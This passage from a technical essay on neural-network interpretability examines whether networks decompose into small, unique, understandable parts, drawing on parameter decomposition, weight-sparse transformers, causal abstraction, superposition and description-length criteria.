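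The new version also changes how the method measures importance. An auxiliary network predicts how important each subcomponent is for a given input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable). The method then weakens each subcomponent by a random amount, leaving at least the fraction of its strength given by its importance. A subcomponent with importance 0.3 keeps at least 30% of its strength, and one with importance 0 can lose all of it. The output should stay the same for any amounts within these limits.

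This requirement guards against subcomponents that don't reflect the network's own computation. Suppose the method created a separate subcomponent for every training example and declared all the others unimportant for that example. With only the right subcomponent switched on, the outputs would match the original perfectly, but the decomposition would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network computes them. Switching on random fractions of the other subcomponents as well would corrupt the output, showing that they had been wrongly declared unimportant.

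But random fractions of many subcomponents tend to average out, so they seldom reveal the worst combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added an adversary that uses gradients to find the fractions that damage the output most. Training then adjusts the decomposition to withstand them.

They also added a penalty for subcomponents that are important on many inputs. The penalty for a subcomponent that is important on n inputs is roughly n × log₂(1 + n). If one subcomponent did two unrelated jobs fifty times each, its penalty would be about 666. Splitting the jobs between two subcomponents would lower the total to about 567.

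### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to an ordinary four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They decomposed only the weight matrices among the roughly 28 million parameters outside the tables that translate between tokens and activations. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of those in use, or 2.1%, had some importance at each token.

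The method's training favours a small number of important subcomponents, so the 2.1% is informative only if the model still works without the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by measuring the model's loss on new text. They also reported how much of the original training the model had needed to reach that loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of original training with the same loss |
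|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, weakened by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

With a loss of 2.94, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens, compared with 15 for the original. The difference is fairly small, but the original model needed most of its training to get from 19 to 15. The last two rows suggest that the "unimportant" subcomponents still matter somewhat, since the model does better when it keeps random fractions of them. The 12% is similar to the result of the GPT-4 test, in which researchers replaced the activations of only one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that such percentages may not be comparable across models.

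The adversary can do much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the difference between the two models' predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and about 67 when all the weight matrices are set to zero. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst fractions, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. The researchers do not aim for complete robustness, because superposition leaves a little interference from inactive parts, which an adversary can exploit in ways that would rarely occur in practice. But they do not know how much robustness is enough, and they suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

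They also compared the method with transcoders by replacing all four feed-forward layers. For a given number of active parts, parameter decomposition increased the loss less, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per layer or active parameters. This comparison favoured parameter decomposition because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on one layer's output at a time. The advantage disappeared when both methods had the same objective, although transcoders did worse when tested on a different objective from the one they were trained on.

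The number of parts is the more important difference for the hypothesis. A transcoder with a larger dictionary uses more features, roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size. Parameter decomposition used between about 6,500 and 7,000 parts, even when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original. (These figures use a stricter definition of "in use" than the 9,972 above.) This suggests that the number depends more on the network than on the researchers' settings, as we would expect if the network has definite parts.

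Parameter decomposition also applies to attention, which the attribution graphs for Haiku held fixed. In the second layer, 15 subcomponents of the query matrix and 48 of the key matrix remained in use. Together they determine which tokens each token attends to, and most span several attention heads. For example, one query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and one key subcomponent responds to "it". Their interaction makes a verb such as "is" attend to an earlier "it", even when the two words are unrelated. This is one of 720 possible pairs, and each contributes separately to attention, so a researcher can at least study how attention selects relevant words one pair at a time.

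### Six parts or 150

Small circuits can be misleading. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make this prediction with all the others switched off. Six were enough, but they gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. The six formed two readable routes. One carried the information that the subject was female from "princess" to the next word, and the other detected the verb and promoted suitable pronouns.

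When the adversary could switch on parts of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. When the researchers repeated the search with the adversary included, the circuit grew to 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. Many of the additional subcomponents probably suppress other predictions. For "The prince lost his crown", the same search gave a circuit of 160 subcomponents that included 95 of the 150 from the first sentence, at the same positions.

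The circuit with six subcomponents looks like a small function graph. It is a simple program, built entirely from the model's own weights, that produces the right word even when "lady" replaces "princess". But it is only part of what the model does, so finding a small sufficient circuit inside a dense network is weaker evidence than it seems. Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the earlier work on subnetworks, including the masks of Csordás and colleagues.

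The 150 subcomponents are only 1.5% of those in use, so the test also supports the idea that a dense network uses a small share of its parts at a time. But 150 is a lot for one pronoun in a four-layer model, and these parts may not all be as simple as the objective is meant to make them. One subcomponent in the circuit responds to women's names and to various other contexts, including scientific writing. Bushnaq and colleagues note that some subcomponents take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input is positive or negative.

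The circuits also show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not what each one computes from its inputs. To get a function graph, researchers would have to work out how subcomponents combine at a neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to study this and found signs that the combinations are relatively simple, but do not consider the evidence conclusive.

Editing is a more practical test of whether a part is separate. Without retraining the model, the researchers changed what one subcomponent writes so that the model completed emoticons with the "o" of a surprised face. However, they had deliberately chosen a behaviour with a few dedicated subcomponents, and a standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

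### Must the weights add up?

The toy networks also do not properly test an assumption behind every version of parameter decomposition. Suppose a network has three mechanisms, A, B and C. If they are separate, there should be weights that run any selection of them, such as θ_AB for A and B without C. Parameter decomposition additionally requires these weights to add up:

θ_ABC = θ_AB + θ_C = θ_A + θ_B + θ_C

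The weights that run A alone must therefore be exactly what A contributes to the full network.

A network could easily violate this. Suppose A and B both feed into the same ReLU neuron, and B usually lowers the neuron's input. Training might make A's weights strong enough to compensate. If we then subtract B's weights, the neuron becomes active too easily, and we would have to weaken A's weights to make A work on its own. So subtracting B's weights from the weights for A and B together does not give the weights that A needs alone.

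Superposition can cause a similar problem. Suppose three features share two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart, and the next layer doubles its input. The three natural components to look for, each doubling the activation along one feature's direction, add up to a layer that triples its input.

A defender of the method can reply that the doubling layer has only one mechanism, because it treats all directions alike and no change to its weights could affect one feature without affecting the others. In that case, the method correctly returns a single component, and a network can have more features than mechanisms. This seems a good answer for this layer, but it does not apply to A and B, which are different mechanisms.

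In the toy network with forty features, each weight belongs to just one feature, so the weights add up trivially. The network with a hundred functions is a harder test because its functions share neurons, but Braun and colleagues could not establish whether it depends on sparse inputs the way true computation in superposition should. For the language model, the total is exact by construction, because an extra term absorbs whatever the subcomponents leave out. The relevant evidence is how well the model works when researchers remove parts. The increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 could mean that some mechanisms do not add up, or only that this decomposition is not yet very good.

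### Training most of the weights to be zero

Another approach is to change the network rather than improve the decomposition. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the share of non-zero weights, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with 2,000 possible inputs would then have two connections on average, which is close to the arities in the theory. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

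To compare these models with dense ones, Gao and colleagues wrote twenty simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance, with every neuron or channel outside the circuit frozen at its average activation. They measured the circuit's size by counting its connections. When a sparse model and a dense model had the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of the dense model's.

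One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron becomes positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, and another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next.

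The circuit for closing lists is even smaller, with 7 nodes and 4 connections. The model must determine whether a list is nested inside another and therefore needs two closing brackets. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Another head predicts two closing brackets if this average exceeds a threshold.

Gao and colleagues used this description to predict that the model would fail to recognise that a very long list is nested. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among a hundred they give only 0.02, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. The whole model, with no parts removed, did make this mistake. Predicting a new failure of the whole model is stronger evidence for the description than reproducing the model's correct answers, because the researchers had not selected the circuit to fit that failure.

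Gao and colleagues also checked whether the circuits are necessary, and found that removing a circuit's few nodes severely harmed performance on its task. These tests do not quite meet the standard that Bushnaq and colleagues propose, because freezing the rest of the network at its average tests only one of many possible states. But a sparse network also has fewer hidden routes to check. The four main parts of the string circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit, so a researcher could examine all of them.

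*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights in sparse models, including a coding model from Gao and colleagues, but not for the weights of dense models. A single weight can still contribute to different circuits on different inputs, so interpretable weights do not necessarily give a simple account of the whole network.

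When Gao and colleagues made the weights of a fixed-size model sparser, its circuits became smaller but its predictions became worse. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of non-zero ones fixed improved both, since training then had more possible connections to choose from. But they could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

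The three circuits they studied by hand were also among the simplest, and each took about a day's work. Their experiments show that networks can do some language modelling with small parts, but not that such parts could produce all of a capable model's behaviour at a reasonable size.

### From the sparse network to the dense one

Dense models could still have small parts despite their larger circuits, because Gao and colleagues counted individual neurons and channels, and the parts could lie along other directions. On one account of superposition, a dense network approximates a much larger sparse one, with many sparse parts sharing each neuron. If so, deleting neurons would be a poor way to isolate those parts. The subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues found across several attention heads would also look large and tangled in a count of neurons and channels.

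Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake with long lists as the sparse model, which is a small piece of evidence that they also average over the text. But other ways of estimating nesting depth might have the same weakness, so the shared mistake does not establish that a dense model contains the sparse circuit.

To connect the models more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before every attention and feed-forward layer, a small network called a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates in the other direction. The training loss penalises translation errors. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of mixtures of the two models, in which the computation starts in one and continues in the other.

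If the bridges were accurate, researchers could study a circuit in the sparse model and make corresponding changes in the dense one. Gao and colleagues call their results preliminary. The bridges are a kind of sparse autoencoder that uses the sparse model's activations as its dictionary, so they can have the same reconstruction errors. A perfect match before and after each layer would be good evidence that the two models pass through the same intermediate values, which is more than matching outputs can show. But it would not show how the dense model computes each value from the previous ones, and the sparse model could still have simpler connections between them.

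Any method that retrains a network may create some of the structure it finds. Do and colleagues describe their similarity-based pruning as a way to uncover compositional subnetworks, but some of that structure may have appeared only during the retraining between deletions. To find out whether the dense network already had these parts, one would have to test it before changing it.

### Wiring chosen in advance

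Some architectures build in composition before training starts. In 2024, Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which are named after the 1957 theorem. Each connection in these networks applies a learned curve to its input, instead of multiplying it by a weight as in an ordinary network, and the nodes add up the results.

Liu and colleagues use smooth curves instead of the theorem's irregular ones and allow more than two layers. A person can plot every curve and sometimes recognise a formula. Each curve takes one input, but a node in a wide layer can add up hundreds of curves. The design therefore does not guarantee a small function graph unless training or pruning removes most of the connections.

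Lin, Briola and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Sparsity as an Inductive Bias for Neural Architecture Design*, use the data to choose a neural network's connections. They build an information filtering network, a map of the strongest dependencies between the input variables. The simplest kind is a spanning tree, which for a hundred variables keeps 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Richer maps also contain groups of three or more variables that all depend on one another. These groups become neurons in a homological neural network. *Information Filtering Networks* (2025) describes how successive layers can build larger groups out of smaller ones. Training adjusts the weights of the connections but not which connections exist.

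Lin and colleagues report that, on artificial tasks with a known hierarchy, these networks recover the hierarchy and keep working as the number of inputs grows, while dense networks get worse. They also report that these networks match or outperform dense networks with many more parameters on a range of real datasets. If these results hold up, they are evidence that some real tasks have solutions with small parts, and that researchers can find a useful layout without knowing the function graph beforehand.

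The method assumes that the inputs that depend on each other are also the ones the target function combines. This is often reasonable, as with neighbouring pixels in a photograph, but it can fail. If the target is the parity of two independent bits, the map has no basis for connecting them, even though neither bit is useful without the other. When a homological network succeeds, its readable layout comes from the map of the data, and a dense network could match its accuracy on the same task with a quite different internal organisation.

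## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

Even if training produces parts, premise 4 could still fail, because researchers who use sound methods might not agree on what the parts are.

### Fifteen ways to multiply four numbers

Multiplying x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ takes three multiplications of two numbers each. There are fifteen ways to arrange them, even if x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ count as the same, including these:

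(x₁x₂)(x₃x₄)

(x₁x₃)(x₂x₄)

((x₁x₂)x₃)x₄

For the inputs 2, 3, 5 and 7, all three arrangements return 210. The intermediate values are 6 and 35 in the top one, 10 and 21 in the middle one, and 6 and 30 in the chain at the bottom. If the inputs are positive, a network could also add their logarithms and take the exponential of the sum, and then none of these intermediate values would appear. All of these function graphs are small and have arity at most two, so compositional sparsity gives no reason to prefer one over another. For ten inputs, there are more than 34 million arrangements.

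Knowing the function therefore doesn't tell us which intermediate results a network computes. It might compute several of these products side by side. Danhofer and colleagues list as open questions which decomposition a network learns and whether anyone can predict or control this. They suggest that the architecture, the training dynamics or the data might determine it. The architecture did so, for example, in the networks that switched between two methods of modular addition as their attention became stronger.

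### Swapping intermediate values

A researcher can tell such graphs apart by changing an intermediate value and checking the output. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies some activations from the second run into the first. Suppose the first input is 2, 3, 5, 7 and the second is 1, 4, 2, 2. If the network computes (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄), copying the activations that hold x₁x₂ replaces 6 with 4, so the output should change from 210 to 4 × 35 = 140. If the network computes (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄), copying the activations that hold x₁x₃ replaces 10 with 2, so the output should change to 2 × 21 = 42.

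The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that matching interventions on the two have matching effects. The map need not pair each variable with a single neuron. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network in which two neurons together represent whether two input bits are equal. One neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the other computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so their activations are equal only when the bits are equal.

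They also give an example of two models that interventions alone cannot distinguish. One is a Boolean circuit that checks whether x₁ equals x₂, whether x₃ equals x₄, and whether the two results agree. With bits coded as +1 and −1, each check is a multiplication, so the circuit again computes (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄). The other model has the intermediate variables x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃x₄, and copies the second to the output. Each model can be translated into the other, because every square is 1 and so multiplying x₁x₂ by x₁x₂x₃x₄ gives x₃x₄. Interventions can be translated too. For example, fixing x₃x₄ at 1 in the Boolean circuit corresponds to making the four-way product copy x₁x₂ in the other model.

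If that counts as a legitimate intervention, the two models agree about everything, so any reason to prefer one has to come from elsewhere. For instance, only the Boolean circuit keeps the arity at two. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not show where a network represents each variable. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the same two models can also have several maps between them.

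### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how many explanations of a network pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they trained networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output. It learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

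Méloux and colleagues tried two common research strategies. The first starts with the circuit. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, kept those that always gave the right answer, and looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate. They found 85 working circuits with an average of 536 valid labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The second strategy starts with an algorithm, here an arrangement of logic gates that computes XOR, and searches for groups of neurons that hold its intermediate values. They tested only two algorithms this way and found 159 placements of these in the network that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

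As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

Many of these explanations probably differ less than the totals suggest. Suppose a neuron adds the two input bits, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. A cutoff between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a cutoff between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Both labels are valid because the method allows only two values per neuron, but describing the neuron as an adder removes the conflict. Two circuits also count as different even if they differ by only one connection. Running a circuit with everything else deleted is also a lenient test, of the kind that gave Bushnaq and colleagues a misleadingly small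 circuit for one pronoun.

The interchange results are harder to dismiss, because two different algorithms passed the same causal test in one network. Méloux and colleagues consider choosing the sparsest explanation, but in their experiments this criterion did not identify a unique one. They also doubt that an entirely different explanation should be rejected just because it has one more node.

Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues had expected this because a network that learns more tasks has to use its activations more efficiently. This is mildly encouraging for large models, which learn many tasks, but they also have far more neurons, and adding neurons increased the number of explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working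 circuits.

### When the map does the work

Méloux and colleagues used fairly simple maps from groups of neurons to bits. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limits on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
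- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer discards information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, this works because the map can carry out the algorithm itself. Each input produces different activations, so the map can identify the input from them, compute whatever intermediate value the algorithm needs, and output that value as if the network had computed it. After a swap, the inverse map can produce activations that lead the remaining layers to the output the algorithm predicts. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

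The condition on information excludes some networks. If a layer keeps only x₁x₃ and x₂x₄, no map can recover x₁x₂ from them. But Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely keeps all the information in its input, if we ignore rounding.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments go further than the theorem by also aligning algorithms with networks that could not do the task. They gave Pythia language models sentences that name two people and describe one giving something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. The algorithm uses one intermediate variable for the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the interchange interventions succeeded almost perfectly even in models with random weights. In a small network for comparing vectors, also with random weights, the interventions succeeded more than 80% of the time on a yes-or-no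 question. With one algorithm for that task, the success rate stayed near 50% under every map, which they attribute to the maps not being powerful enough.

The usual reply is to limit the map. A map that can only rotate the activations can select directions but cannot carry out the algorithm. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only after full training, and their success roughly followed the model's own ability. Another check is to test the map on new material. The flexible map failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. Both checks make the test much more informative. However, a network might store some values in a nonlinear way, and a researcher who allows only linear maps would miss them.

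Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Suppose the gender neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the verb direction is −1 for both, with positive values producing "are". A researcher swaps activations along a third direction, halfway between the other two. Copying the activation along this direction from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence changes the pair (−3, −1) to (0, 2). The verb becomes "are", so gender appears to control the verb.

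Checking the model's output on ordinary sentences would expose this error, since the model does not write "the woman are". A false explanation is a more serious problem when it predicts the right outputs. The same paper reports such spurious features in real models, for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. It concludes that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

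### Parts that share neurons

Superposition makes the parts harder to locate, because many operations can share the same neurons. Suppose a network has 100 input features, each either 0 or 1, and must compute AND for all 4,950 pairs using only 1,000 neurons. Each neuron connects to each input with a probability of one in ten, and outputs the sum of its connected inputs minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. Any two inputs have about ten neurons in common. These neurons all output 1 if only those two inputs are on, and 0 if only one of them is. Their average therefore gives the AND of the pair, and each neuron contributes to about fifty pairs.

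The answers are approximate. If one input of the pair and an unrelated third input are both on, about one of the ten neurons is connected to both, so the average is around 0.1 instead of 0. A later layer can filter out such small errors as long as few inputs are on at once.

Two theoretical papers from 2024 examine how much a network can compute in superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Kaarel Hänni and colleagues) constructs networks of width d that imitate sparse Boolean circuits about d^1.5 wide. For 1,000 neurons, that is roughly 30,000 gates per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Micah Adler and Nir Shavit) proves that for a broad class of problems, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, or around 100,000 for 1,000 neurons. This limit comes from the number of weights, because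 they have to specify which operations to perform.

A network of this kind has a valid function graph with an arity of two, but no neuron belongs to only one node. A search through subsets of neurons, like the one by Méloux and colleagues, would therefore not find the graph. Researchers who look for directions or weight components may do better, although decomposing the weights also depends on whether the mechanisms' weights sum to the network's weights. The small errors also cause a problem for premise 4. Removing one operation slightly disturbs the others, so a test cannot require an exact match, and a more tolerant test lets more wrong explanations pass.

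### Fewer features and less interference

Do and colleagues argue that compositional sparsity should reduce superposition. They call features monosemantic (having one meaning) when their directions are all at right angles, and measure interference by the squared cosine of the angle between two directions, averaged over all pairs. For r features in a space of d dimensions, with r greater than d, this average is at least

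(r − d) / (d(r − 1))

They reason that a compositionally sparse function needs fewer building blocks, so r is smaller and the lower bound falls. With d = 100, the bound is 0.0090 for r = 1,000 features and 0.0050 for r = 200. The bound is zero whenever r is no greater than d.

The bound correctly gives the lowest interference that is geometrically possible, but a network's actual interference can be much higher. Directions chosen at random in 100 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 0.01, whether there are 1,000 of them or 200. Reducing the number of features from 1,000 to 200 would therefore almost halve the bound without changing the average interference between random directions. With 50 features the bound is zero, but random directions would still average 0.01, and the geometry would also allow a network to use 50 nearly identical directions, with an average squared cosine close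 to 1.

A weaker version of the argument works if the network actually represents fewer features. If the directions are random, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to about 10 for 1,000 features and about 2 for 200, so fewer features can mean less interference in total. But the theorem that Do and colleagues rely on shows only that a network with fewer units could compute the function. A trained network may use many more than it needs, like the networks that learned a separate addition routine for each pair of numbers.

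A neuron can also respond to several features even when their directions are at right angles. In a layer with two neurons, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but both neurons respond to both features. Do and colleagues find that features are closer to right angles in their pruned networks than in unpruned ones. However, similarity-based pruning deletes neurons that resemble others, so a decrease in overlap is unsurprising. The result is evidence about the pruning method more than about compositional sparsity.

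### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

If several circuits explain a behaviour, the smallest is an obvious choice, but finding it can be infeasible. The XOR network with three neurons per layer has 18 connections, so there are 262,144 subsets to check. With five neurons per layer, there are 40 connections and about a trillion subsets. Méloux and colleagues therefore left out the larger circuits in their later experiments, so their counts are lower bounds.

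Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024) that many versions of the problem are intractable for simple feed-forward networks, even with a search that avoids checking every subset. Several remain intractable when an approximate answer is enough. Like the results about learning from examples, these apply to the worst case, so the networks people train may be easier, but nobody has shown that they are.

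Some less demanding searches are fast. A researcher can put 1,000 parts in any order and look for a point at which the first k parts are enough for the behaviour but the first k − 1 are not. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about ten tests. The resulting circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal, works and has at least one part it cannot do without, but it may still contain hundreds of useless parts.

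Deleting parts one at a time, and keeping each deletion that does no harm, takes longer but can continue until every remaining part is needed. The result still depends on the order of deletion. Suppose either of two independent routes is enough to produce a behaviour, and one has three parts while the other has ten. If the first deletion breaks the short route, the search ends with the ten-part route. If it breaks the long route, the search ends with the three-part route. Either circuit can be good enough for locating the behaviour or planning an edit, but to claim that nothing else in the network produces the behaviour, one would also have to search for other routes.

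### Choosing a decomposition for a purpose

Sharkey and colleagues describe the search for the right parts as carving networks at their joints. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues object that this assumes a single natural set of joints. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as one step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description gives the one real mechanism. Williams and colleagues think the same holds for neural networks, where the best decomposition depends on whether a researcher wants to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. In their view, researchers should judge decompositions by how well they serve such aims.

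This seems right about levels of detail. The seven comparisons in the tournament and the thousands of multiplications that carry them out can both be correct descriptions of one network. But the tournament and the chain are at the same level, and they predict different intermediate values. If a network runs only the tournament, the chain is a wrong description of it, whatever the researcher's purpose. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the purpose and the kind of simplification before they counted, so most of the conflicts they found are not differences of level.

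An explanation of a network may not need to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions. If two explanations of a network agree about every input and intervention that anybody cares about, an engineer can use either. Problems arise when the explanations disagree about something that matters, such as whether a model uses an applicant's gender, and tests have not yet revealed the disagreement.

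Combining criteria narrows the choice considerably. Simplicity cannot distinguish (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) from (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄), which have the same size and arity, but swapping intermediate values can. For the two models that Geiger and colleagues translate into each other, swapping cannot distinguish them but simplicity can. Testing maps on new inputs reveals which ones have memorised their examples. Geiger and colleagues likewise think that the question of which maps to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. The old philosophical worry that almost any physical object implements almost any computation also relied on maps with too few restrictions.

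None of this guarantees that only one explanation remains possible, and researchers have hardly begun to check this in large models. Bushnaq and colleagues found a stable number of parts in a language model using parameter decomposition, but two runs could each produce 7,000 parts and still divide the model differently. A more direct test would be to repeat the decomposition from different random starting points and count how many parts match.

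## Whether small parts make a network understandable

Suppose repeated decompositions of a language model produced matching parts, and everyone agreed on what the parts were. Under premise 5, a person could then understand the parts and how they fit together. Whether that is true depends partly on the person. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a function interpretable to a user if the user can translate its inputs into familiar terms, reason about them and reach the same answers as the function. By this definition, understanding comes in degrees, because a user may reach the same answer as the function on some inputs but not others.

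Nobody can check a network's behavior by trying every input, since even a picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ versions. If ten yes-or-no concepts captured everything in the picture that affects the network's answer, there would be only 1,024 cases to check. Small parts help in a similar way, since a part with two binary inputs has only four cases. But a person who has checked every part must still work out what the parts do together, and the difficulty depends on how many parts there are and how they interact.

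### The cost of an explanation in bits

Gauderis and colleagues compare explanations by their description length, the number of bits needed to state something in a given code. They require the explanation of each part to be detailed enough to reconstruct what the part computes, within a chosen tolerance. Otherwise a researcher could label every part "a mathematical function", which would be true but useless. Among the explanations that meet this requirement, they prefer the one with the lowest total cost:

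total cost = wiring + parts + interpretation

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe which part feeds which and what each part computes, for example by listing its weights. A computer can calculate it once somebody has chosen a code. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to translate the parts into terms the reader understands, so it differs from reader to reader.

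The worked example is a small network that takes 64 numbers and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each element of the network's diagram (a box or a wire) counts as 16. Treated as a single block, the network has 256 weights and three elements, for a total of 2,096 bits. Another version, with a hidden layer of four values that feeds both the animal output and the colour output, has 208 weights and ten elements, or 1,824 bits. Removing an unnecessary connection between the hidden layer and the colour output leaves 200 weights and nine elements, or 1,744 bits.

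Going from one block to three added 112 bits to the description of the wiring and removed 384 bits from the description of the parts, so the representation became 272 bits shorter. Gauderis and colleagues derive a rule, the parsimony criterion, under which a new decomposition gives a more concise explanation only if it shortens the representation by at least as much as it lengthens the interpretation. If it took an extra 300 bits to explain what the four hidden values mean, the single block would be the better explanation, even though its representation is longer.

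Nobody knows how to measure the difficulty of interpreting a representation. Researchers have mostly studied the length of representations, but a short one can be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the file it compresses.

### Does compositional sparsity keep the wiring manageable?

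Dividing a network into smaller parts makes each part easier to understand but adds connections between them, and a reader could not work through an exponentially large diagram of the parts and connections. Gauderis and colleagues appeal to compositional sparsity, expecting the diagram to grow only polynomially because "the semantics approximated by the model admit a sparse decomposition", where "semantics" means the function that the network computes.

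A polynomial bound still allows far more parts than anyone could read, as with the function graphs for large photographs. Suppose a function of 1,000 inputs has a graph of a million parts, the square of the number of inputs, and each part has two inputs. Specifying where each part's input comes from takes about 20 bits, so describing the wiring alone takes 40 million bits, or 5 megabytes. At one minute per part, reading the graph would take a person more than eight years of full-time work.

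It is also unclear which graph the bound applies to. In the strict version of the framework, dividing a part must not change the function that part computes. The only graph that compositional sparsity then guarantees is the network's own arithmetic, which is about as large as the network.

In the looser version, only the final output has to stay approximately the same. A researcher could then replace the tournament for finding the largest of eight numbers with the chain, and the resulting graph would be correct for the function but not for the network's method. When they compare existing techniques, Gauderis and colleagues point out that methods matching only the whole output can find more natural parts, but a part of the original network may then correspond to nothing in the new version. Compositional sparsity therefore does not guarantee a small graph that matches the network's method,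 and whether one exists depends on what training produced.

### Explanatory optimism

Even a small and faithful graph might consist of parts that no one can understand. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always improves an explanation if, under the code used, any decomposition with a shorter representation is also at least as easy to interpret. This follows almost directly from the assumption, since compression then increases neither the length of the representation nor the difficulty of interpreting it. The hard part is finding such a code, and they suggest one that gives short descriptions to structures people tend to find readable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones.

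This suggestion rests on the principle of explanatory optimism, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi formulated as a conjecture. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, though they may need plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids. The weak form covers only most of what is important. Both forms are limited to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", a term that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

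The principle would be false if models relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect a model's behaviour but cannot be explained to a person. They consider the principle a precondition for mechanistic interpretability, but say they offer no argument for its truth. They think researchers in the field should consider working on something else if somebody disproved even its weak form.

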